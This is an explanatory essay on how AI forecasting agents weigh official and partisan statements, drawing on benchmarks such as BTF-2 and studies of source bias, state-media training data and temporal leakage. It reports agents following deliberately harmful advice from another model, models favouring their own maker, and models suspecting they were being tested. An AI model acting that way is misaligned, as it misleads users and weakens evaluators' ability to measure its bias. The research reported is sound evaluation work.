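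The best reply to the charge of taking sides is that the model applies the same rule to every speaker. Suppose the opposition says that the alarm rule will be late. It would probably say this 90% of the time if the rule was going to be late, and 80% of the time if it was going to be on time. The ratio is only about 1.1, so the opposition's prediction lowers the estimated chance of the rule being on time only from 41% to 39%. The model discounts both sides' statements because both have a motive to make them. If it simply accepted the ministry's statements, it would favor whoever held office.

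Using the same rule for every speaker can still give biased results if the model chooses its inputs unfairly. It might judge a government it favours by the record of all governments, and one it dislikes by that government's worst year. Choosing the comparison group before seeing who is speaking would prevent some of this. Evaluators can also swap the names of parties or countries and check whether the estimate changes. They should do this in several languages, because bias may vary between them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* began with American English, although early results suggested that the main forms of bias were similar elsewhere.

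Selective reporting is harder to prevent. If a model mentions missed deadlines only when one party is in power, its answers will mislead people even if every figure is correct. The *Model Spec* lists selective emphasis and omission among the ways a model could steer its users. A model that mentions one government's record should do the same for other governments in similar cases.

Applying the same rule to everyone can produce different probabilities. Suppose one government has met 60% of its announced deadlines over many years and another has met 20%. Giving each a 40% chance of meeting its next deadline for the sake of balance would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.04 for both, and would make the less reliable government look twice as reliable as it is.

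## How well current models weigh statements

Forecasting tests offer the most direct evidence of how models treat official statements, because later events show which statements deserved belief. One of the most detailed is Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). It uses pastcasting, in which the forecaster sees only documents from before the outcome of an event that has already happened.

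### The BTF-2 test

The questions came from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in October 2025 and looked up the answers later. Liptay and colleagues dropped those with unclear wording or timing problems, which left 1,417. Many are about whether a government, court or company will do something by the end of the year, so official statements often bear on them. The answer was yes for about 27%.

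Each agent was a language model that could search a frozen copy of the web. It typically read 5 to 20 pages in full, then gave a probability. Its instructions were to forecast as accurately as possible, with no advice on how to do so.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 27% | 0.198 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
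| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |
| FutureSearch's own forecaster | 0.119 |

Grok answered only 1,300 of the questions, and FutureSearch's score covers 1,367. Liptay and colleagues work for FutureSearch, which sells forecasts and so benefits if ordinary agents appear to need improvement. But the company has published the questions, the answers and its own forecasts, so outsiders can check much of the work.

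Human experts then examined 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts. These were roughly the least accurate 5%, plus the 5% on which it did worst compared with FutureSearch's forecaster. The experts still thought most of these forecasts were good, since unlikely things sometimes happen. They found significant reasoning errors in 24. Some of the errors were technical, such as arguing that an extreme outcome was unlikely when a milder one would have counted. Others came from misjudging whether leaders would do what they said, or from missing what those leaders stood to gain.

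### Threats and refusals taken at face value

On 28 September 2025, the Academic Staff Union of Universities, which represents Nigerian lecturers, gave the government 14 days to meet its demands. The union began a two-week warning strike on 13 October. Its president, Chris Piwuna, told reporters that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The forecasting question was whether the union would call a nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of the year, so the warning strike, which began two days before that period, did not count.

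Opus 4.6 gave this a 72% chance, and 75% when Liptay and colleagues ran it again. It treated Piwuna's words as its main evidence and noted that warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones, including a strike of about eight months in 2022. But at the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin a longer one. This was still a threat, but the union had not yet made the decision. The agent recorded the planned meeting in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. It mentioned that the two sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, but gave this little weight.

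FutureSearch's forecaster gave 30%. It put more weight on the progress in the talks, and also considered that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike and that universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and gave the government a month. In November its national office denied rumours of an indefinite strike, and on 23 December it signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise. There was no further strike that year.

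Going from 30% to 72% multiplies the odds by six. Piwuna's warning could not justify a likelihood ratio that large, because a union hoping for a better offer would say much the same as one determined to strike. The history of strikes was better evidence, and a forecaster who relied on it might reasonably have gone above 30%. The outcome doesn't show that Piwuna was bluffing, since the government offered more money.

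FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes a case in which Opus 4.6 gave too much weight to a refusal. On 6 October 2025, President Trump ordered his envoy, Richard Grenell, to stop all diplomatic outreach to Venezuela. The model then gave only a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact with the other by 31 December. Its explanation was that this would take "a dramatic reversal" of Trump's decision, although it also mentioned his history of reversals. Trump phoned Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 21 November and delivered an ultimatum. Both men later confirmed the call.

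Trump's order was good evidence about the following week but much weaker evidence about the following twelve weeks, because he could reverse it at any time with a phone call. A hostile conversation also counted as contact, so the answer could be yes without Trump changing his mind about Maduro. FutureSearch thinks most people would have been more sceptical than the agent, but gives no human forecasts on the same question.

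The agent made a similar mistake about Israel and Lebanon. The speaker of Lebanon's parliament had declared an American-led initiative "collapsed", and Opus 4.6 put the chance of the two countries announcing direct talks by the end of the year at 3%. Its notes cited an article about American pressure for such talks. Military officers from both sides were already meeting through the UN peacekeeping force, and on 3 December civilian envoys joined them.

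### A true statement given too little weight

Opus 4.6 could also be too sceptical. In 2025 Brazil's finance minister, Fernando Haddad, said the circular economy bill, which covers the reuse of materials, was a government priority. The lower house had repeatedly put the bill on its agenda without voting on it. On 15 October the Opus 4.6 agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by year-end, and 35% in a second run, while FutureSearch's forecaster gave it 70%. The bill passed on 29 October, 12 days before Brazil opened COP30, the UN climate summit.

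Haddad's statement was weak evidence by itself, because ministers call many bills priorities. The summit made the statement much stronger evidence, because it gave the government a reason to want the bill passed by a particular date. In its first run, the agent searched 17 times for the bill's number and progress, but never for the summit. It also gave more weight to industry's 11 September complaints than to a 24 September agreement meant to settle them.

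That miss was partly a failure of research. Liptay and colleagues tested how much research matters by giving all four models the same ready-made summaries and not letting them search. Opus 4.6's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.141. Much of Opus's lead therefore came from finding better evidence, and it was not the best at judging evidence that someone else had collected.

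FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* reports that Opus 4.6 gave a 25% chance that the US transport department would announce road safety grants by the end of 2025, because the department had been processing such grants at about a tenth of the previous administration's pace. The department announced $982 million in grants on 23 December. FutureSearch argues that officials had been saving the money for one large announcement. This is possible, but outsiders would have seen the same thing if the department had been hurrying to finish before the end of the year.

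An agent can also rely too much on what a government has done before. The European Union had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran every two or three months during 2025, and Opus 4.6 gave a 95% chance of another amendment by the end of the year, but none came. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the earlier changes led up to an October deadline, and that a large package in September had completed the work. The agent had noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but it still based its forecast on the earlier pattern.

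### Why the misses don't give a rate of gullibility

The 18% figure (24 out of 130) does not measure how often Opus 4.6 is gullible, because the 24 errors include excessive scepticism and technical mistakes as well as misplaced trust, and the experts reviewed only forecasts that turned out badly. If the Nigerian lecturers had gone on strike, the agent's 72% forecast would have scored 0.08 and FutureSearch's 30% would have scored 0.49. Nobody would then have picked the agent's forecast for review, even though its reasoning would have been just as weak.

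Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they left out forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. If the agent trusted officials too much on 100 questions, and the officials turned out to be right on 75 of them anyway, experts who read only the misses could find at most 25 of the 100 errors. Comparing the agent with a better forecaster shows that someone could have done better with the information available, but the sample is still biased because it includes only the disagreements that the better forecaster won.

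Opus 4.6's gullibility was probably either mild or confined to a minority of questions. Its stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 7 percentage points (the square root of its overall calibration error, 0.005). If it had believed most officials, the gap would probably have been larger, unless opposite errors cancelled out.

### Noticing motives in simple and realistic settings

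Controlled experiments can change a speaker's motive while keeping everything else the same. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a game in which one player estimates an answer and then sees another player's number, which is either advice or an answer the first player has secretly observed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the secretly observed answers, which were not chosen to influence anyone, than towards the advice. The models also moved further when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it.

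Wu and colleagues then gave ten language models the advice scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. Each language model rated how trustworthy the adviser was, how attractive the incentive was, and how good the recommended product was likely to be. If a language model weighs motives consistently, the rational model of vigilance should predict its third rating from the first two. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

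Models trained to reason at length before answering did worse. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.71 and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the adviser spoke to it directly, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. The second role is closer to what a chatbot does when a user asks about a ministry's announcement.

The results were much worse with real advertising. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models for the same kinds of rating. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The models did worse on longer adverts. In one set-up, even with the added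 sentence, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest quarter.

These figures measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, and nobody checked the quality of the products. All 300 speakers had been paid, so their incentives probably varied less than those in the invented scenarios, which would lower the correlation even for a careful reader. The models also date from 2024. But the drop in correlation is large, and most official statements resemble the adverts more than the scenarios, because they are long and omit what the speaker gains.

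### Following advice that the model can see is bad

More recent models have a related weakness when they act for a user. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, on 24 tasks built from real scams, malware sites and security flaws. For example, a model might have to pick the best deal from four online listings, one of them a scam. A second model, which had the right answer, sent it suggestions that were either helpful or deliberately harmful.

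Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice cut it to about 31%. Agents that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting harmful advice.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step) before they saw its result. The average rating was −0.47 for harmful advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The ratings usually distinguished good advice from bad, but the models' choices often didn't reflect them. Similarly, Opus 4.6 had noted the Nigerian union's planned meeting but didn't take it into account.

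Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found that models can compare a rival's words with its actions when the task requires it. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn they declared an intention and separately chose an action, and the two didn't have to match. One model inferred from a rival's "pattern of mismatched signals" that it should assume deliberate deception. But the game required the models to assess their opponent's credibility on every turn, and a user asking about a ministry's announcement rarely requests such an assessment.

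### Who said it and how often

Models also respond to the type of source. Schuster tested this with invented facts about invented people, places and organisations, so that the 13 models couldn't answer from their training data. Each model saw two conflicting values, such as two dates of birth, with a different source for each. Governments usually ranked above newspapers, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both to individuals and social media users.

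The ranking is sensible for a date of birth, because civil registry officials have good records and little reason to lie. The experiment didn't include claims in which the government had a stake, such as a denial that it had planned an invasion, so it can't show whether the models would rank a government lower on such claims.

Repeating a single social media user's claim could be enough to overturn this ranking. The number of times a claim appeared mattered more than the number of sources behind it. When two social media users made the same claim and the prompt listed both names above a single table, the models still mostly chose the government's claim. When the table appeared twice, once under each name, they chose the users' claim instead. A model that generally ranks ministries above social media users could therefore still choose whichever claim appears more often in its search results.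 This can also favor ministries, since news outlets often copy their press releases.

### State media in the training data

A model can discount a ministry's claim only if it knows the claim came from the ministry. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for government-directed text in CulturaX, a large public collection of web pages used for training. They compared its Chinese documents with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for an official app. More than 3.1 million of them, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

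Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who filtered out those websites would miss most of them. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated articles, which suggests that their developers trained them on similar text.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, a small model with little Chinese in its original training, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China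 is a democratic country.

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the share was about 50%. When an AI model was the judge, the share was higher for larger models, at 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models also tended to favour the government more in the country's own language where the press was less free.

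A more favourable answer may be just as accurate, and people who write in Chinese may differ from those who write in English for reasons other than state control. The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. The experiment with Llama 2 makes state media a plausible cause, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. The main models in the study are old, although Waight and colleagues report repeating several of the tests with the newest models available when the paper came out.

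Training removes the speaker's name from a claim, which is a practical problem for forecasters. A model that retrieves a Chinese government statement can take into account who made it and why. But if the model was trained on thousands of articles that copied the same claim, it may present the claim as background knowledge.

### Newer models on BTF-3

FutureSearch's *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* (2026) gives results for more recent models on 2,386 questions. On the 2,015 with a yes-or-no answer, Claude Opus 5 had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.137 for GPT-6 Astra, which ran at a low reasoning setting. FutureSearch's own system scored 0.112. These figures aren't comparable with the BTF-2 scores because the questions are different. Opus 5 was also trained on data from closer to the questions' dates than its rivals were, although FutureSearch found no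 sign that it had learned the outcomes in training.

FutureSearch examined the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other models by the widest margins, and found that in most of them it had correctly doubted that something would happen by a deadline. That kind of scepticism would have helped Opus 4.6 in the Nigerian case. But the biggest wins are as biased a sample as the worst misses. A model that doubted every deadline would also have some big wins, and it would have been wrong about the Brazilian bill. Opus 5's overall score, which also counts such losses, was the best of any single model, so its scepticism was probably selective.

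A model's score also depends on the software that runs it. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 when it ran in its developer's own agent software, at about four times the cost. The same change made no significant difference to Opus 4.8 at a comparable setting. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* also lists the benchmark's results, but it takes them from FutureSearch, so it isn't a second measurement.

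### Fixes that researchers have measured

| Fix | Where researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to consider the speaker's motives | 300 adverts, three models from 2024 | Highest correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Warning that advice may be manipulative | 24 agent tasks, six models from 2026 | Success rose by 18 points with harmful advice and fell by 16 with helpful advice |
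| Rating the suggested action separately from the advice | The same 24 tasks | Success rose by 36 points with harmful advice and fell by 17 with helpful advice |
| Training the model to ignore repetition | One small model, Gemma 3 4B | Effect of repetition fell by up to 79% |
| Adding a long prompt of forecasting tips | BTF-2, Opus 4.6 | No change (0.131) |
| Averaging the forecasts of four agents | BTF-2 | 0.125, against 0.130 for the best single agent |
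| Making related forecasts consistent | BTF-3, nine agents | Brier score improved by 0.0003 to 0.0031 |

The first four fixes change how a model treats a speaker or source, and the others aim to improve forecasts generally. Both of Robinson and colleagues' fixes made agents more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Their stronger fix has one copy of the model identify the suggested action, a second rate that action without reading the advice, and a third choose an action independently. A formula then updates an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5. The agent follows the adviser only if this estimate is higher than the agent's own expected success rate.

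That rule is very strict at first. With Robinson and colleagues' settings, the estimate after the first suggestion is

usefulness = 0.5 + 0.25 × v × |v|

where v is the rating from −1 to 1. An agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time will therefore override its own choice only if v is above about 0.89. An average piece of helpful advice, rated 0.54, raises the estimate only to 0.57, so the agent ignores it. The rule suits an adviser who may be a criminal. Applied to a statistics office that is usually right, it would throw away a lot of good evidence.

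Schuster also tried telling models to assess each source's credibility and not to be swayed by repetition. This helped, but usually didn't fully restore the original ranking. Training worked better. A copy of Gemma 3 4B learned to answer prompts with repeated claims the way the original model answered them without the repetition. When prompted to consider the sources, the copy kept at least 72.5% of the original model's preference for governments. Nobody has shown that the method works on large models or ordinary news articles.

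Averaging a model's runs helps when different runs make different mistakes. It would not have helped with the Nigerian strike, where Opus 4.6's two runs average 73.5%, or with the Brazilian bill, where they average 32.5%. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a test on 177 past questions in which recalibration improved a model's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. But recalibration adjusts all of a model's probabilities by the same formula, so it can't help a model judge which minister to believe.

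The consistency check in FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* looks for forecasts that make little sense together, such as an 8% chance that Russia invades some European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. It could also catch an agent that believes a minister's promise in one question and doubts it in another. All nine agents improved with the check, four of them by a statistically significant amount, but Opus 5 gained almost nothing.

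Splitting questions into parts brought a larger gain. Bosse and colleagues improved a Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 this way. For an official promise, the parts might be whether the government still wants the policy, whether it has the votes, and whether it has enough time.

FutureSearch also recommends asking a model to list what each person involved is trying to achieve, so that the user can add any motive it missed. It doesn't report measuring how well this works. In the Brazilian case, the agent learned about the climate summit on its second run but still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

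## How to test whether a model gives statements the right weight

A tester can check whether a model gives official statements the right weight by asking for each forecast twice, once with the statement hidden and once with it visible, and comparing the change with what governments then did. A good Brier score shows only that the model forecasts well overall. The example below uses 200 government promises with deadlines.

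### Setting up the test

1. Choose the promises by a fixed rule. For example, list every dated promise in the press releases that 20 governments published in one month, then draw 200 at random. Picking promises from the news would favour those that caused an argument.
2. Label each promise's type, the speaker's rank and the cost of breaking it before anyone looks up the outcomes. A labeller who knows that a promise failed may be tempted to call it vague.
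3. Write down what will count as keeping each promise, how to treat late or partial action, and which documents will settle the matter.
4. Save copies of the pages that were available just after the promise, and let the model search only those.
5. Remove the promise and every article that mentions it, then ask for a probability. Put them back, start a new session and ask again. Average several runs of each version, because a model's answers vary by chance.
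6. Have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts look up the outcomes.

The question must not reveal the promise. A tester can ask "Will the subsidy be lower on 30 June than it is today?" instead of "Will the ministry keep its promise to cut the subsidy by June?"

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that uses a fixed rule to draw the same number of questions from each of nine sources and spread them across subjects. If a model skips a question built from a dataset, the benchmark enters a forecast of 50%, so the model can't avoid being scored on hard questions by skipping them.

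The tester should include only promises whose deadlines have passed. A promise due in 2030 may already have been kept, but it can't yet have been broken, so including promises that were kept early would make governments look too reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knew that the question had resolved by 2025 could rule out "yes", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a forecaster who knew when they had resolved.

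### Working out the weight

Suppose the model's average forecast is 30% without the promise and 75% with it, and governments kept 110 of the 200 promises.

| | Probability | Odds | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the promise | 30% | 0.43 | |
| Forecast with the promise | 75% | 3.0 | 7 |
| Promises kept | 55% | 1.22 | 2.9 |

The model gave a promise a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. If 30% was a sound starting point, the outcomes support a ratio of only about 2.9 to 1. With 200 independent promises, the 55% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the right ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.8. The model gave promises too much weight, by more than chance would explain.

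The excess raises the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.20², or 0.04. A forecaster who says 75% for all 200 promises scores 0.29, compared with 0.25 for one who says 55%.

The tester can't tell from these outcomes whether 30% was a sound starting point, because all 200 measures came with a promise. The tester needs another sample of similar measures, chosen without regard to whether anyone had promised them. If governments adopted 45% of those, the right ratio for the promises would be only 1.5. The model's final forecasts would still be 20 points too high, but the model would have started too low and overreacted to the promises even more than if 30% had been right.

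Averaging forecasts can also distort the ratio. Suppose the model moves half of its forecasts from 10% to 60% and the other half from 50% to 90%. The averages are still 30% and 75%, which imply a ratio of 7, but the actual ratios are 13.5 and 9. It is safer to calculate the ratio separately for groups of promises with similar starting forecasts.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose another model gives every promise a 55% chance. Half of the 200 promises had no law or signed contract behind them, and governments kept 30 of those 100. The other half did, and governments kept 80. The model's average forecast matches the overall rate of 55%, but it is 25 points too high for the promises without legal backing and 25 points too low for the rest. This adds 0.06 to its Brier score in both groups.

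The tester should therefore repeat the calculation for each type of statement, using the labels assigned before the outcomes were known. Smaller groups give less certain results. With 50 promises of one type, the margin of error is about 14 points, so comparing four types properly takes closer to 800 promises than 200.

### Changing one detail at a time

A tester can also alter a single detail of a statement and see whether the forecast changes as it should.

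| Change | What the forecast should do |
|---|---|
| Swap the speaker's name or country | Stay the same, unless the speakers' records or incentives differ |
| Translate the question and documents | Stay the same |
| Add a signed contract or a penalty to a free promise | Move towards the promised outcome |
| Add another article quoting the same press release | Stay almost the same |
| Swap the model's maker for a rival | Stay the same, unless the companies' records or incentives differ |

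These comparisons need fewer promises than the main test because each promise is compared with an altered copy of itself. They can reveal an inconsistency before anyone knows whether the promise was kept.

Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a large test of this kind in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political subjects. Each model rated every text under ten conditions, one with no author given and nine that attributed the text to different authors, such as another AI model or a person from France, China or the United States.

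All four models agreed less with a text when told it came from a person in China. The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 points overall and 24 on international relations, where Grok 2 dropped by 14 and OpenAI's o3-mini by less than 3. DeepSeek rated one text supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the one-China principle. The texts were opinions, so no rating was correct, but the stated author alone should not have changed the models' judgment of how well a text argued its case.

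Swapping speakers cleanly takes some care because the speaker's name may also appear in the body of an article. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), which examines how AI agents choose between search results, replaces such names with "the website" and shows the source only in the web address. It tests each pair of results with the real sources and with the sources swapped, showing the pair in both orders each time so that a result's position doesn't affect the comparison.

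Differences in wording can also skew the results. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares a wrong answer from a "verified source" with the same wrong answer from a user who claims to be an expert. Its main prompts also differ in wording and in where the claim appears, so the paper adds versions that change only the speaker.

The effect of language is harder to isolate, because a Portuguese question about a Brazilian ministry differs from an English question about a French one in both language and country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the two by testing different combinations of prompt language and named country. *Same question, different history* (2026) asks models who invented various things and finds that the language of the question affects which country's claimants they mention. Language made little or no difference on its control question,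 about magnetic resonance imaging, where all the claimants are associated with English. A test of promises could include a similar control, using promises in which no country has a stake.

The tester should use both flattering and hostile claims. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek rated China's leader, Xi Jinping, more favourably than three Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese. The more favourably DeepSeek and a GPT model rated a leader, the more they agreed with flattering falsehoods about that leader. The link was weaker for hostile falsehoods, some of which DeepSeek refused to discuss. A test that used only hostile claims could miss this bias.

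### Testing a model on its own maker

A model may give its own maker's statements too much weight. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 prompts. Other models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

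A test for whether a model favors its maker should include other companies' models scoring the same stories, because the maker's scandals may really be milder than its rivals'. Suppose company A's models give an average score of 0.60 to stories about A and 0.45 to stories about other companies, a gap of 0.15. If the other companies' models give the same two sets of stories 0.50 and 0.45, then 0.05 of the gap is there because A's stories are milder, and the remaining 0.10 is partiality.

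| Maker | Estimated partiality |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

A score of 1 would mean a company's models were entirely favourable about their maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else. The results for Alibaba, Meta and Google are too close to zero to show any partiality. At each of the other four companies, the newest model was the least partial. This could be real progress, but newer models may also be better at noticing a test. Two Claude models voiced some suspicion of being tested in at least 23 answers.

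*Value Leakage* (2026) is closer to forecasting, because it asks for probabilities. One question was how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and the prompt mentioned either the model's own maker or another company. The name shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude models gave a lower probability when the prompt mentioned Anthropic. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models leaned slightly against Google. The two studies' results for OpenAI differ, perhaps because discussing a scandal is a different task from estimating a probability.

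Neither study tested how much models believe a company's promises. To test this, a researcher could attribute the same pledge, to publish a safety report by a certain date, to each of several AI companies and give every version to models from all of those companies.

### When the answers should differ

A model can give two speakers' statements different probabilities without being biased. Suppose it gives one government's promises a 65% chance of being kept, on average, and another's 45%. If the first government kept 60 of 100 comparable promises and the second kept 40, the 20-point gap is about right. If both kept 50, the gap probably reflects prejudice, though with samples this small the difference between the two records has a margin of error of about 14 points.

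To separate prejudice from knowledge, the tester can state the speaker's track record in two prompts that differ only in the speaker's name. For example, both might say that the speaker met 12 of its last 20 deadlines. If the forecast still changes with the name, the tester should look for another good reason, such as one speaker having more to gain from a false promise. The tester can also use invented countries, although a model may weigh a made-up ministry's statements differently from a real one's.

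### When the model already knows the outcome

Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training or search results. It is especially harmful here because it can hide credulity. If leaked information shows that a government cut a subsidy, the model might estimate the probability of the cut at 95% without the government's promise to make it and 96% with the promise. The promise would seem to have almost no influence, even if the model would treat any new promise as reliable.

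Partial knowledge is enough to distort a score. In Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, the model of leakage is

share of the Brier score removed = w × (2 − w)

where w is how far the leaked information pulls the forecast towards the outcome, from 0 to 1. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 40% and the event happened, for a score of 0.36. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway to the truth gives 70% and a score of 0.09, which removes three-quarters of the error.

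Search engines can return information from after a cutoff date even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* by searching for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. On 93 questions where Google had revealed the answer, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 using only pages without later information and 0.11 using pages with major later information.

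Some leaks came from pages whose owners had kept updating them. For a question about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. An old article on the same subject had no leaks itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

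El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of pages instead of live search. A tester who has to use live search can add the barriers that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses: a date filter, a model that checks results for leaks, data tools that stop at the forecast date, and a block on the websites used to settle the questions.

Saved pages can still leak later information if a modern search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. FutureSearch's frozen archive has this weakness because it uses a live search to find and order pages before removing those it hasn't saved.

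### Leaks from training

The safest way to avoid leaks from training is to use promises made after the model's release. A developer's stated training cutoff is less reliable. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could describe a meeting held in November when the prompt told it that its knowledge extended to that month. The model may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the meeting in October, but a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the promises is prudent.

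Telling a model to forget what it learned about later events doesn't fully work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer 477 questions using only what was known before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events they had probably seen in training and on events they couldn't have seen. In politics and geopolitics, which many official statements concern, it closed only 33%.

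The questions from before the cutoff might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training had ended in September. On later questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, so its earlier lead probably came from leakage.

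A tester can also check for leaks by changing the date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) gave three models past American figures for growth, inflation and interest rates and asked for a forecast one year ahead. It then presented the same figures as if they came from around 2030. A model that used only the figures should have given the same range of forecasts both times, but none of the three did. The test isn't conclusive, because a model might treat 2030 differently for reasons other than a leak, and a model with a leak might still pass.

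A common test for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers in training, compares its scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this test can't separate leakage from a legitimate advantage, because models have more information about the months just before their training ended. They scored five models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which is the same pattern that leakage would produce. More questions of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. The tester needs outside information, such as the scores of a similar model known not to have seen the answers, or a cutoff date precise enough to show a sudden jump in the scores.

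Claude Opus 5's training data ran to May 2026, and FutureSearch's latest benchmark asks for forecasts as of late April or May 2026, so the training data could have included some of the outcomes. FutureSearch checked for this in several ways. The most useful check was a quiz on surprising events from May 2026, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. Opus 5 got none of the five questions right, which suggests that it retained little from the end of its training period. FutureSearch also found that the model's lead did not shrink on later questions, and that its reasoning cited no sources from after the forecast date. These findings are weaker evidence, given Zhang and Stadie's result and Li and colleagues' finding that leaked knowledge can influence a model's answer even when its reasoning shows no sign of it.

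### Questions chosen for doubt

Most questions on forecasting websites are about events whose outcome seems uncertain. Few people would write a question about a routine promise that a ministry is almost sure to keep, so a set of questions from these sites makes governments look less reliable than they are.

Suppose governments make 800 routine promises and keep 70% of them, and 200 disputed promises and keep 35%. The overall rate is 63%. The rate on a website with questions on 50 of the routine promises and 150 of the disputed ones would be about 44%. A model tuned on those questions would learn to give too little weight to ordinary announcements.

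Questions written from old news tend to be about things that happened, because journalists report what happened more often than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set by exploiting patterns in how the questions were written.

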